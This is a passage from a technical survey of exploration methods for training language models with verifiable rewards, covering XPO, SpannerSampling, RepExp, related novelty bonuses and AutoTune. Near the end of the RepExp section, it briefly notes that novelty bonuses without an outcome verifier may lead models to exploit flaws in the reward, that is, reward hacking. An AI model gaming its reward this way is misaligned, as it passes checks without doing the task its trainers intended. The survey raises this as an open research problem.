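where y₂ is now a sample from the base model and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term favours values of θ that make the base model's usual responses less likely. Among the values of θ that fit the rewards about equally well, XPO therefore prefers one that will lead it to try something else. Its data cost is at most of order d² · log(1/δ)/ε², whatever the coverage. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 10,000.

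The bonus makes the minimisation much harder. The normalising constants cancel in a difference between two responses' log-probabilities, but log π_θ(y₂) on its own includes the logarithm of a sum over every possible response. The regression error is a convex function of θ, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The bonus term is concave, and adding it can create many local minima with different values. No one knows a polynomial-time method for finding the lowest one, even when there are few possible responses.

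### Why someone still has to find the good response

Foster and colleagues use an example to prove that keeping computation low requires good coverage. There is one prompt with a very large number, Y, of possible responses, and only one of them earns a reward. The base model gives that response with a small probability, say 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it always gives the same useless response, whose features are all zero. The features of the rewarded response form a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and the best θ is that same vector.

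An algorithm could submit responses to the verifier without sampling them first, but each guess has only about a 1 in Y chance of being correct. It could sample from the base model, which takes 10,000 attempts on average to find a correct response. With a strong oracle, it could also pick a θ and sample from π_θ, which helps only if θ points close enough to the hidden direction.

With 8,000 features and β = 0.05, raising the probability of the good response to one half requires ⟨θ, φ⟩ to be about 0.46. A randomly chosen θ of length 1 has a chance below 10⁻³⁶⁸ of reaching that value. A typical one raises or lowers the probability of the good response by about a quarter of its value. The algorithm can't improve its guesses gradually, because every query before the discovery returns the useless response or a reward of zero.

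The theorem covers any algorithm that must succeed on all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most C. With rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs at least Y/8 reward queries or, up to a constant factor, at least

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

sampling queries. The first term reflects the difficulty of guessing the hidden direction, and the second reflects the ceiling on C. In the example, each of these two is about 22,000, so the smallest of the three is C = 10,000.

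Deliberate exploration can still avoid almost all the verifications. An algorithm that ignores repeated copies of the useless response could sample about 10,000 responses but verify only two, whereas Online DPO would verify thousands of copies.

The result is a worst case in two respects. There is only one prompt, so the algorithm can't find the hidden direction by practising on easier problems that share it. The algorithm also receives features but not the log-probabilities of sampled responses. Foster and colleagues note that, for models outside the linear class, log-probabilities might provide extra information, which would make a similar lower bound harder to prove.

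### SpannerSampling, step by step

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs little data, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to C. It first collects a small set of informative pairs of responses, called the spanner, then uses what it learned from them to explore further.

The algorithm works with pairs because it learns from differences in reward. For each pair, it computes an uncertainty score, which is high when the difference between the two feature vectors points in a direction that earlier pairs hardly cover. To build the spanner, it repeats these steps:

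1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the base model and compute their uncertainty score.
3. If the score is at most a threshold ν, discard the pair without verifying it and sample another, up to a limit of T_span pairs.
4. If the score is above ν, verify both responses, add the pair to the spanner, and move on to the next prompt.

The spanner stays small no matter how many pairs the algorithm samples. Each pair added to it makes similar pairs less uncertain, so in d dimensions the algorithm can add only about d/ν² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising T_span therefore requires more samples but does not raise this limit on the number of verifications.

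More samples also make the spanner less likely to miss something important. Suppose 10,000 pairs of responses sampled from the base model for one prompt include none with a high uncertainty score. High-uncertainty pairs then probably make up no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the pairs the model generates for that prompt. If C is 100, replacing one response in each pair with a response from the best policy makes high-uncertainty pairs at most 100 times as common, or about 1% of the total. Ignoring them therefore does little harm.

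The second phase runs for T_exp rounds:

1. Fit θ by least squares to all the reward differences observed so far.
2. Draw a prompt and sample a comparison response y₂ from the base model.
3. For any candidate y₁, use the estimated difference in reward between y₁ and y₂ if the pair's uncertainty score is at most ν. Otherwise, set the difference to zero.
4. Sample y₁ with probability proportional to π₀(y₁ | x) · exp(difference/β).
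5. Verify both responses and add them to the data.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the T_exp policies at random and returns it.

Step 3, which Foster and colleagues call truncation, is the opposite of an exploration bonus because it ignores the estimated advantage of an uncertain response. Without truncation, a badly estimated θ could enormously raise the probability of a response that the base model almost never produces, and sampling from the resulting policy would take too much computation. The algorithm sets ν so that, with high probability, any estimated difference that is not truncated is wrong by at most β. The exponential in step 4 is then wrong by at most a factor of e, so on most prompts the policy raises no response's probability by much more than a factor of C.

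### Sampling from a policy that no network represents

Step 4 requires samples from a distribution that the algorithm can't sample from directly. The algorithm therefore uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its estimated reward.

Suppose the base model gives response A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.02, the estimated reward of B is 0.5 higher, and β = 0.1. The exponential weights are 1 for A and e⁵, or about 148, for B. After rescaling, the target policy should give B about 75% of the time, about 38 times as often as the base model does. A rejection sampler can do this by keeping every B and, on average, one in 148 A's. It keeps 2.7% of all samples, and about three quarters of those are B. Each accepted response therefore takes about 38 samples on average, the same factor by which the policy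 raises B's probability.

SpannerSampling estimates the rescaling constant from a separate batch of base-model samples, because the constant isn't known in advance. As a safety margin, it sets the limit on the probability ratio to 8e² · C, or about 59 times C. With C = 100 and 1,000 exploration rounds, the published settings require about 196,000 samples to estimate the constant for a single response. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but it would still need a rough value of C, which is usually unknown.

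The extra computation continues after training, because the returned policy generates each response by filtering samples from the base model. The number of samples needed per response is proportional to C, up to logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning a network to imitate the accepted responses would be a natural way to avoid this sampling, but the guarantee does not cover the fine-tuned network.

### What the guarantee costs

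Apart from logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ, the theorem gives

data cost ≤ d²R² / (β · min{ε, β}),

computational cost ≤ C · (R²/β²) · (data cost)².

The factor d² reflects the number of weights to estimate, and a smaller β makes the policy more sensitive to errors in those estimates. C appears only in the computational requirement, through the number of pairs the algorithm samples for each prompt and through rejection sampling. The data requirement is squared because both the number of prompts and the number of pairs per prompt grow with the number of exploration rounds.

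| | Reward queries | Sampling queries |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least min{C, exp(R/β)} in the worst case | Same as reward queries |
| XPO | At most about d²/ε² | No known polynomial bound |
| SpannerSampling | At most about d²R²/(β · min{ε, β}) | At most about C · (R²/β²) · (reward queries)² |

When the permitted error ε is smaller than β, SpannerSampling's bound on the amount of data needed grows like 1/ε, while XPO's grows like 1/ε², so halving ε doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which gives the objective a sharply curved peak, so small errors in θ reduce the objective very little.

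The bound on computation is polynomial but enormous. If R = 1, d = 10, β = ε = 0.05 and C = 1,000,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, online DPO may need a million verifications, while SpannerSampling needs about 40,000, or 25 times fewer. But its bound on sampled responses is about 6 · 10¹⁷. The hidden states of language models typically have thousands of dimensions, and with d = 4,096 even the number of verifications rises to nearly 7 billion. The theorem therefore describes how these requirements grow, but the actual numbers are no guide to a practical training run. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on factors other than C can be reduced.

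### Can a better training objective do the same?

Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it verifies is a fresh sample from some π_θ in the policy class. XPO is proper because it changes only the training objective and then samples from the resulting model, and online DPO is proper too. SpannerSampling is improper because it discards some samples before verification and uses truncated policies that lie outside the class.

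Foster and colleagues show that proper algorithms face an extra obstacle by turning a logic puzzle, Max-k-DNF, into a training problem. The puzzle is to choose values for variables that satisfy as many of m clauses as possible, where each clause requires up to k variables to have particular values. In the training problem, each clause becomes a response, and θ encodes the chosen values. There is also one useless response, which the base model gives almost every time.

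With 100 clauses of three variables each and β = 0.05, the base model assigns the 100 clause responses a combined probability of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. This probability rises to about one third if θ satisfies half of the clauses, but stays below about 0.13% if θ satisfies none.

With enough samples, a proper algorithm could discover every clause response and its features, but it can't choose to verify one of them. It must find a θ that makes clause responses common, which requires finding a good solution to the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids this obstacle by sampling from the base model until a clause response appears and then verifying it.

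The proof runs a hypothetical proper algorithm on this problem and answers every reward query with zero. These answers can be wrong only when the algorithm verifies a clause response. If it has a substantial chance of doing so, one of its θ's satisfies a useful share of the clauses. If it doesn't, the zeros are rarely wrong, so its final policy must be good, and that policy's θ provides the solution. Either way, a proper algorithm that needs little data and runs in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β) would solve a hard approximation problem surprisingly fast.

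### The assumption that failed in October 2026

Foster and colleagues assessed how hard that approximation problem is by assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproved. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve 3-SAT with n conditions in time 2^o(n), where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n.

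The hypothesis is false. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. Its algorithm makes no random choices, but the hypothesis rules out such algorithms too, so the randomised version falls as well. Foster and colleagues' theorem about proper algorithms has therefore lost its support. The implication they proved is still correct, but it now starts from a false premise and establishes nothing about proper algorithms.

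The result could probably be restored under the weaker assumption that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time 2 to a power of log n. By the proof's argument, an efficient proper algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(log³ n), which is far faster than the new algorithms. For a problem with about a million conditions, log³ n is about 8,000 with logarithms to base 2, whereas the corresponding expression in OpenAI's bound is about a million. The refutations do not affect the weaker assumption, but Foster and colleagues stated a different one.

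The refutations don't provide a fast way to run XPO either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. It is again an open question whether changing the training objective alone can achieve efficient exploration, even for linear softmax policies. The lower bound from the hidden response and the guarantee for SpannerSampling still hold, because neither relies on the hypothesis.

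### Exploring one step at a time

All of these computational requirements depend on the coverage of complete responses, where the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios at its steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the best policy always takes the right step while the base model takes it half the time. The ratio is then 2 at each step and 2²⁰, or about a million, for the complete solution.

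If an algorithm could recognise a correct step as soon as it appeared, it would need about two samples per step, or 40 in total. Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling is designed to make this kind of saving. The computation it needs is polynomial in the token-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single next token. If we treat each step in the example as a token, that coefficient is 2.

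The algorithm works backwards from the last position to the first. At each position, it collects informative partial responses and learns which next tokens lead to good results. It can return to an earlier partial response and continue from there by including that text in the prompt. The verifier still checks only complete responses. The method also works if each action is a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, because the amount of computation it needs does not depend on the number of possible actions.

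This saving requires a stronger form of realizability, in which the best policy is linear softmax in the features of the partial response at every token. A reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this, because the value of a token depends on what can follow it.

Foster and colleagues show the difference with responses of two tokens, each a or b. The base model chooses both tokens at random, β is 1, and the response "ba" earns about 3.3 more reward than any other. The best policy multiplies the odds of "ba" by 27 and produces it 90% of the time. One token at a time, it chooses b first with probability 14/15 and then a with probability 27/28. Now suppose the features are identical for the two first tokens and differ only once the response is complete. A linear softmax policy over complete responses can still produce "ba" 90% of the time. A policy that chooses tokens one by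 one can't distinguish the first tokens, so it must choose each with probability 1/2 and can produce "ba" at most half the time.

For reasoning, the assumption means that a linear function of an unfinished solution's features must indicate how promising each next token is compared with the alternatives. Foster and colleagues consider this a fairly minimal requirement for token-level policies and compare it with standard assumptions in reinforcement learning. But it may be hard to meet in proofs, where a dead end may look sound for many steps. Foster and colleagues also describe the multi-turn theorem as a proof of concept, because its guarantee scales much worse than SpannerSampling's with everything except coverage.

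A related result suggests that rough information about partial solutions may not be enough to make search efficient. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that searches by sampling needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the response, with or without an approximate reward model to guide it. In one proof with such a reward model, a hidden random sequence fills two thirds of the response. If there are B choices at each of T steps, a search that tries Q candidates finds the target with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). With two choices at each of 30 steps, a search that tries 1,000 candidates has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The multi-turn algorithm avoids such cases by assuming features that let it generalise from the partial solutions it has tried to those it has not.

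## Can a model's hidden states show which answers are new?

Foster and colleagues' algorithms need features that show how responses differ, and a model's hidden states are a natural candidate. Tuyls and colleagues' RepExp uses these states to choose varied responses for verification or to reward variety during training. RepExp often found correct answers with far fewer verifications, and it kept models trained with GRPO able to solve problems that the base model could solve given many attempts. The evidence that it leads models to new reasoning is much weaker.

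### Measuring novelty

RepExp measures novelty with an elliptical bonus. Let a vector h of d numbers describe each response. If the earlier responses have vectors h₁ to h_n, the bonus of a new response is

b(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_nh_nᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that makes Σ invertible. Each earlier response enlarges Σ in its own direction, which lowers the bonus of later responses that point the same way.

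Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and there are two earlier responses, both at (1, 0). Then Σ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so b(h) = h₁²/3 + h₂², where h₁ and h₂ are now the coordinates of the new response.

| New response | Bonus |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), a repeat | 1/3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.12 + 0.64 = 0.76 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |

All points with the same bonus lie on an ellipse, which gives the method its name. The bonus also depends on the vector's length. A response at (0, 2) has a bonus of 4, although it points in the same direction as (0, 1).

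The formula comes from linear regression. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ², and each unknown weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. Given the rewards of the earlier responses, the expected squared error in predicting the average reward at h is σ² · b(h). In the example, the observations reduced the uncertainty about the first weight to a third of its original value and left the uncertainty about the second unchanged. The bonus b(h) does not depend on the rewards, so a program can compute it before verifying the new response.

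The bonus also generalises counting. If responses fall into d categories and each response's vector has a 1 in its category's position and zeros elsewhere, a response whose category has appeared n times gets a bonus of 1/(λ + n). Counting fails for long responses because almost every one is unique. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) had already used the elliptical bonus as a continuous version of counting, for agents in environments where states rarely repeat exactly.

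### Choosing which responses to verify

In its simplest use, RepExp selects k responses from a pool of N without training the model:

1. Sample N responses to a prompt from the model.
2. For each response, average the last-layer hidden states over all its tokens.
3. Multiply each average by a sparse random matrix that reduces it to 512 numbers, then subtract the mean over the pool.
4. Pick one response at random.
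5. Pick the response with the largest bonus relative to those already chosen, and repeat until there are k.

A random projection like the one in step 3 roughly preserves the distances between vectors while making the matrices much smaller. The algorithm also avoids inverting Σ from scratch. If Λ is the current inverse and h is the latest choice, the new inverse is

Λ − (Λh)(Λh)ᵀ / (1 + hᵀΛh),

which takes on the order of d² operations.

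In a pool of 99 algebraic solutions at (1, 0) and one counting argument at (0, 1), subtracting the mean moves the algebraic solutions to (0.01, −0.01) and the counting argument to (−0.99, 0.99). The counting argument's bonus is then about 1.96 and an algebraic solution's is about 0.0002, so the algorithm chooses the counting argument by its second pick, whatever it picks first. Random selection would need 50.5 picks on average to find it. But nonsense with equally unusual hidden states would get the same bonus, so the method works only if correct answers are common enough among the unusual responses.

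In one comparison, hidden states averaged over all tokens were more than twice as efficient as those of the last or second-to-last token alone.

### Strong models and hard problems benefit most

Tuyls and colleagues tested selection on models from the Qwen-2.5, Llama, Phi and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2025, MBPP+ (378 Python problems) and Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They generated 6,400 responses per problem, or 8,192 for AIME.

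Their measure, samples-to-correct, is the average number of responses the verifier has to check to find a correct one. If it picks at random from a pool of N responses, c of which are correct, the average is (N + 1)/(c + 1). With 63 correct responses out of 6,400, that is about 100.

RepExp improved this measure for most combinations of model and task. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the improvement exceeded 50% on every task except AIME 2025. Selection almost always helped the strongest models, but it gave no benefit or did harm when used with weak ones such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. This pattern suggests that a model's hidden states can guide a search only if they reflect meaningful differences between solutions.

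The method also helped most on hard problems. The researchers measured difficulty by how many attempts another model, GPT-4o mini, needed. On the hardest Game of 24 problems, RepExp made Phi-4 three times as efficient. Easy problems leave less room for improvement because random selection already finds a correct answer within a few picks.

Tuyls and colleagues also generated the pool in five ways for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH. RepExp was 3 to 6 times as efficient as random selection with four of them, including a low sampling temperature and two rules that exclude improbable tokens. It didn't help when they raised the temperature to 1.5, which makes improbable tokens more common. They suspect that the less coherent text this produces looks new in the hidden states but doesn't contain more correct answers.

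The method reduces the number of verifications but not the amount of computation, so it makes sense only where verification is expensive, as in protein design, where a real test requires laboratory work. The researchers generated 2,048 protein sequences at each of 214 lengths and counted a sequence as plausible if a structure-prediction program gave it high scores. Random selection needed an average of 240.3 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 6.7 for RepExp. The result is promising, but the program's scores are only a proxy for laboratory results.

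### Exploring while writing

A variant of RepExp avoids the large pool by changing the model's choice of tokens as it writes. For each candidate next token, it computes the hidden state h that the model would have after adding that token. It then adds

w · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

to the token's score, where w sets the strength of the bonus and Σ comes from the tokens of earlier complete responses to the same prompt. With w = 1, a token whose square root is 0.5 larger than another's gains a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, in its odds against that token. The current response does not contribute to Σ, because penalising similarity to its own earlier text could push it off topic.

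Tuyls and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 of the hardest MATH problems that GPT-4o mini had solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Ordinary sampling solved more problems with few attempts, and the variant overtook it only after about 512 to 640 attempts, depending on w. Each step of the variant also requires at least one extra pass through the network to evaluate up to 128 candidate tokens, so at equal computation its advantage would be smaller and might disappear.

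### Turning the bonus into a reward

For training, RepExp adds the bonus to the verifier's reward:

reward of yᵢ = V(x, yᵢ) + w · hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ.

Σ now includes every rollout in the group, even yᵢ itself. A rollout that would have bonus b if Σ included only the others now has bonus b/(1 + b), which is always below 1. Statisticians call this quantity a leverage score. In the two-dimensional example, the response at (0, 1) now has a bonus of 1/2 instead of 1. Tuyls and colleagues set w to 0.01, used groups of eight rollouts, and reduced each hidden state to 32 numbers, or 128 for the AIME experiment.

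With such a small w, the bonus hardly matters in a group that contains both correct and wrong rollouts. If two of eight rollouts are correct and have bonuses of 0.9 and 0.3, their rewards are 1.009 and 1.003. GRPO divides by a standard deviation of about 0.43, so their advantages are both close to +1.73 and differ by about 0.014.

In a group where every rollout is correct, the effect is much larger. The verifier's rewards cancel as usual, which leaves only the bonuses, and dividing by their standard deviation also cancels w. The advantage of a rollout is therefore

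(its bonus − mean bonus) / (standard deviation of the bonuses),

however small w is, apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, seven have identical features, and the eighth has different ones. If λ is small compared with the difference, the bonus is about 0.02 for each of the seven and 0.875 for the eighth. The eighth then has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, the same as if only the eighth were correct. The RepExp code in the training library verl keeps the bonus in such groups and divides by the standard deviation by default.

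The bonuses also depend on the choice of λ. If all eight rollouts differ in unrelated directions and λ is negligible, each gets a bonus of 7/8, so the bonus doesn't favor any of them. This limit is easy to approach with eight rollouts and 32 features, so the choice of λ determines which differences affect the bonuses.

When every rollout in a group is wrong, the same cancellation would reward the most unusual failure as strongly as GRPO normally rewards a rare success. Tuyls and colleagues found that this hurt performance, so they turned the bonus off for such groups. The code sets every bonus in a group to zero if no rollout is correct.

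| Rollouts in the group | Plain GRPO | GRPO with RepExp |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | No update | No update |
| Some correct | Favours correct rollouts | Almost the same as plain GRPO |
| All correct | No update | Favours unusual correct rollouts |

RepExp therefore has no direct effect on problems where every rollout fails, which is where a model most needs exploration. It acts mainly on problems the model already solves reliably, though the variety learned there may carry over to harder ones.

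### What training with the bonus achieves

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, on MATH, and on 4,096 competition problems, using AIME 2024 as the test for the last. They compared RepExp with plain GRPO and with Unlikeliness, an earlier method that gives more reward to correct responses with low probability under the current model. They ran each method three times per task and sampled 256 attempts per test problem from each trained model.

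Plain GRPO did better than the base model with few attempts and worse with many, the same loss of variety seen in other experiments. RepExp preserved or improved the base model's results with many attempts, with limited losses with few. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 equalled GRPO's pass@256, so it needed about a third as many attempts. Across the three benchmarks, RepExp matched GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts, and Unlikeliness's with 2.1 to 4.1 times fewer. On AIME 2024, however, Unlikeliness was slightly better than RepExp up to about 64 attempts.

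The AIME result is less certain than the others. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and the researchers used the same 30 to choose the best checkpoint of each run and to test it. This probably raises the scores of all methods, so it does not obviously favour RepExp, but it makes a comparison on so few problems less reliable. The researchers also tested Unlikeliness without the original method's other changes, such as a strong KL penalty, to isolate the effect of the reward.

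On MATH, each training step took about 1.37 times as long as with plain GRPO, because a frozen copy of the base model had to process every response to compute its hidden states. Using the hidden states of the model being trained would avoid this extra pass. Training with a KL penalty already requires running the base model on each response, so computing the hidden states would not require another pass.

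### New reasoning or unusual text?

To test whether RepExp goes beyond sharpening, Tuyls and colleagues sampled one response to each MATH test problem from the base model and from the models trained with GRPO and RepExp. They computed the base model's average log-probability per token for each response. GRPO's responses were more probable under the base model than the base model's own, as sharpening predicts, while RepExp's were less probable. RepExp's shift towards improbable responses was larger on GSM8K.

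This shows that RepExp changed what the model writes, but a response can be improbable without containing improbable reasoning. A change of style can move the histogram more than a change of method. In a 200-token solution, replacing ten common connecting words with odd ones, each of which lowers the log-probability by 5, reduces the average log-probability per token by 0.25 without changing the mathematics. If the solution instead takes a different approach at ten points, each time choosing a step with probability 0.2 over one with probability 0.8, the average falls by only 0.07, even though the base model is about a million times less likely to take this route.

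The histogram also combines correct and wrong responses, so a model can lower its average by making unusual mistakes. The larger shift on GSM8K may come from how GRPO treats groups in which every rollout is correct. These groups are more common on easy problems, and the bonus alone drives their updates. The bonus then rewards any change that makes the hidden states unusual, including a change of wording, as long as the answer stays correct.

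Later experiments raise similar doubts. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RepExp as a baseline for their own exploration method. They trained two models with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averaged ten scores from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each table entry gives the percentage without RepExp, then with it.

| Model and algorithm | Average of ten scores | MATH, pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@128 |
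|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 56.6 → 57.3 | 79.4 → 78.0 | 46.7 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DAPO | 56.0 → 56.1 | 81.2 → 79.6 | 43.3 → 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 60.6 → 69.8 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 63.3 → 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 63.2 → 70.4 | 76.8 → 74.4 | 73.3 → 83.3 |

In all four cases, RepExp raised the average but lowered pass@16 on MATH. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were small, and a difference of 3.3 points on AIME is a single problem. Qwen3-4B gained much more. With GRPO, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.9% to 37.3%, so RepExp also helped when the model had only one attempt.

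The fall on MATH conflicts with the original experiments, which used one of the same models. The training differed in several ways. For example, Yang and colleagues used 2,000 MATH problems instead of 7,500. They also measured pass@k only up to 16 on this benchmark.

They also measured variety in the text itself, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO on MATH. One measure compares the sentences of different responses to the same problem, and the other is the share of a response's equations that appear in no other response. In this run, the model trained with RepExp, which rewards unusual hidden states, scored below plain GRPO on both measures, whether 8 or 128 responses were compared. Its responses were about 25% longer, averaging 407 tokens against 326.

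Yang and colleagues' own method uses a small network to steer the model as it writes. When the model finishes a sentence and is uncertain how to continue, the network chooses a word such as "However" or "Since" and makes it more probable. The method produced more varied responses than plain GRPO and scored an average of 1.1 to 2.8 points above the best competing method. The small network had first learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the baselines had no such help. Without this training, the method's pass@16 on MATH was 79.6%, almost the same as plain GRPO's 79.4% and above RepExp's 78.0%. Its pass@1 was 64.0%, below RepExp's 64.9%.

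A more direct test of new reasoning would count the problems that a model solves after RepExp training but the base model fails even with many more attempts. Average pass@k does not show this number. The existing results support the narrower claim that RepExp can preserve, and sometimes widen, the range of problems a model solves.

### The gap between RepExp and the theory

RepExp's measure of uncertainty comes from the same theory as SpannerSampling, and Tuyls and colleagues describe their selection algorithm as a simplified, practical adaptation of SpannerSampling. No theorem covers the full training method, which differs from the theory in several ways.

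SpannerSampling keeps every informative pair it has verified, while RepExp resets Σ for each new group of rollouts. Suppose the features only record which of several methods a response uses, λ = 1, and a counting argument appears once in every group. RepExp gives it a bonus of 1/2 each time. If Σ were carried over between groups, the bonus would fall below 0.01 after 100 appearances. RepExp therefore rewards variety within a group, even if the model has already used the same few approaches many times. This suits the goal of keeping several solutions available, but it does not systematically search for untried ones.

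The theory also assumes fixed features. RepExp keeps the hidden states fixed by computing them with a frozen copy of the base model, but it draws a new random projection at every training step to encourage variety in more directions. A response's features therefore change from step to step. GRPO also updates the whole network, so the trained model may not be a linear softmax policy.

Even the link between the bonus and prediction error holds only if the reward is close to linear in the features. When the reward comes from a verifier, a weighted sum of averaged hidden states would have to separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Averaging may lose the information needed to do this, because a single wrong sign can make a long solution fail but hardly change the average over its tokens.

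*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows the theory more closely. It also takes features from a frozen model's last layer, but it keeps the same random projection throughout training and measures novelty against all past comparisons. A lemma justifies the size of its bonus under a statistical model of human preferences. The lemma does not extend to RepExp, because it applies to learning from comparisons between responses rather than from an outcome verifier.

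### Other ways to reward novelty

Counting becomes practical again if it applies to final answers instead of whole responses. Tuyls and colleagues describe a method by Song and colleagues that gives a larger bonus to answers that have appeared less often. This works only when there are few possible answers. It also treats an algebraic solution and a counting argument as the same if both end in 42, whereas hidden states might distinguish them. But a model cannot earn the bonus for a new answer by rephrasing an old solution.

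Curiosity methods reward responses that a model predicts poorly. In random network distillation, a predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Its error is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs, so it can be used as a bonus. Unlike RepExp, this method retains information from earlier training because the predictor keeps learning, but it requires an additional network.

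*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses such a bonus in rounds of exploration that alternate with rounds of optimisation for correct answers. This method outperformed DAPO with the same amount of computation for reinforcement learning. Because the two goals are separate, no single update needs a weight to balance novelty against correctness. In RepExp, that weight largely disappears in groups where every answer is correct.

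Dai et al. (2026), in *CDE*, combine two signals of curiosity: the perplexity of a response, which is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities, and the disagreement between several estimates of the expected reward, which they connect mathematically to counting. In their analysis, the perplexity bonus penalises overconfident errors and promotes variety among correct responses. The method scored about three points higher on AIME than standard RLVR. Odd wording also raises perplexity, so perplexity alone has the same weakness as the likelihood histogram.

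Some tasks allow a more concrete definition of novelty. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs. An attempt earned the bonus if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The agent trained only on correct answers gained more new abilities than the one with the bonus, although a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. The base model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus may have had little to add.

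Researchers have also extended novelty bonuses to tasks without an outcome verifier. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes RepExp as an optional addition for such tasks. An unusual response may then exploit a flaw in the reward instead of solving the task. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration here without encouraging reward hacking.

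## What is gained when a model chooses which problems to train on?

Exploration bonuses change which responses a model learns from, but a model can also get more out of its rollouts by choosing which problems to attempt. In an autocurriculum, the model's performance determines the training order, so most of the training goes to problems it still gets wrong. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce the training needed to reach high accuracy. Their proof uses boosting, a classical method that trains each weak predictor on what the earlier ones got wrong, then combines them into an accurate one. Researchers use simpler methods in practice, which often save rollouts but vary in their effect on accuracy.

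### The setting and its assumptions

Problems arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner wants an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. It searches a class Π of next-token models. The main theorems make three assumptions about the class and the problems:

- Realizability: Π contains a model π* that answers every problem correctly.
- Unique answers: each problem has exactly one correct answer.
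- Determinism: each model in Π always chooses the same next token after the same text. The base model can still sample at random.

How much data learning requires depends on the Natarajan dimension d, which measures how flexible the class is. Suppose we take a set of unfinished texts and choose two possible next tokens for each. If Π contains a model for every combination of these choices, then seeing the right token for some of the texts doesn't rule out either token for the others. d is the size of the largest set for which this is possible. Twenty texts have 2²⁰ combinations, so a class with d = 20 contains at least a million models. In general, d is at most log₂|Π|.

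The resources required also depend on sequence-level coverage, C_seq. For every problem, the base model must assign a probability of at least 1/C_seq to the complete chain of thought that π* would produce. This is stricter than requiring a good success rate. Suppose a base model can generate 100 correct solutions to a problem, each with probability 0.001. It succeeds in one of ten attempts on average, but C_seq is at least 1,000 because π* produces only one of those solutions.

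Without a curriculum, the learner samples about C_seq responses to every problem, up to a logarithmic factor. It discards duplicates, wrong answers and any response with a probability below 1/C_seq. At most C_seq responses can have a probability of 1/C_seq or more, so each problem has a short list of acceptable solutions. The learner then picks the model in Π whose responses appear on these lists most often. The procedure takes about d/ε problems, and therefore about d · C_seq/ε rollouts. If a teacher supplies the chains of thought instead, the learner needs about d/ε demonstrations.

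### How AutoTune works

Rajaraman and colleagues call their algorithm AutoTune when a teacher writes the solutions, and AutoTune.RL when the learner has to find them by sampling from the base model. Both versions follow the same steps:

1. Train a model until it is wrong on at most a quarter of the current mix of problems.
2. Run every model trained so far on fresh problems and verify the answers.
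3. Give each problem a weight that depends on how many of the models solved it, and keep the problem with a probability proportional to that weight.
4. Train a new model on the problems kept, and return to step 2.
5. After k rounds, answer new problems by a plurality vote of the k models.

The weight is the probability that the next model's answer will decide the final vote, assuming that each later model is right with probability 3/4. If r of the first j models solved a problem, the weight is the probability that exactly ⌊k/2⌋ − r of the k − j − 1 models after the next one will solve it.

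Take 32 problems and three rounds, and let every model make as many errors as the algorithm allows.

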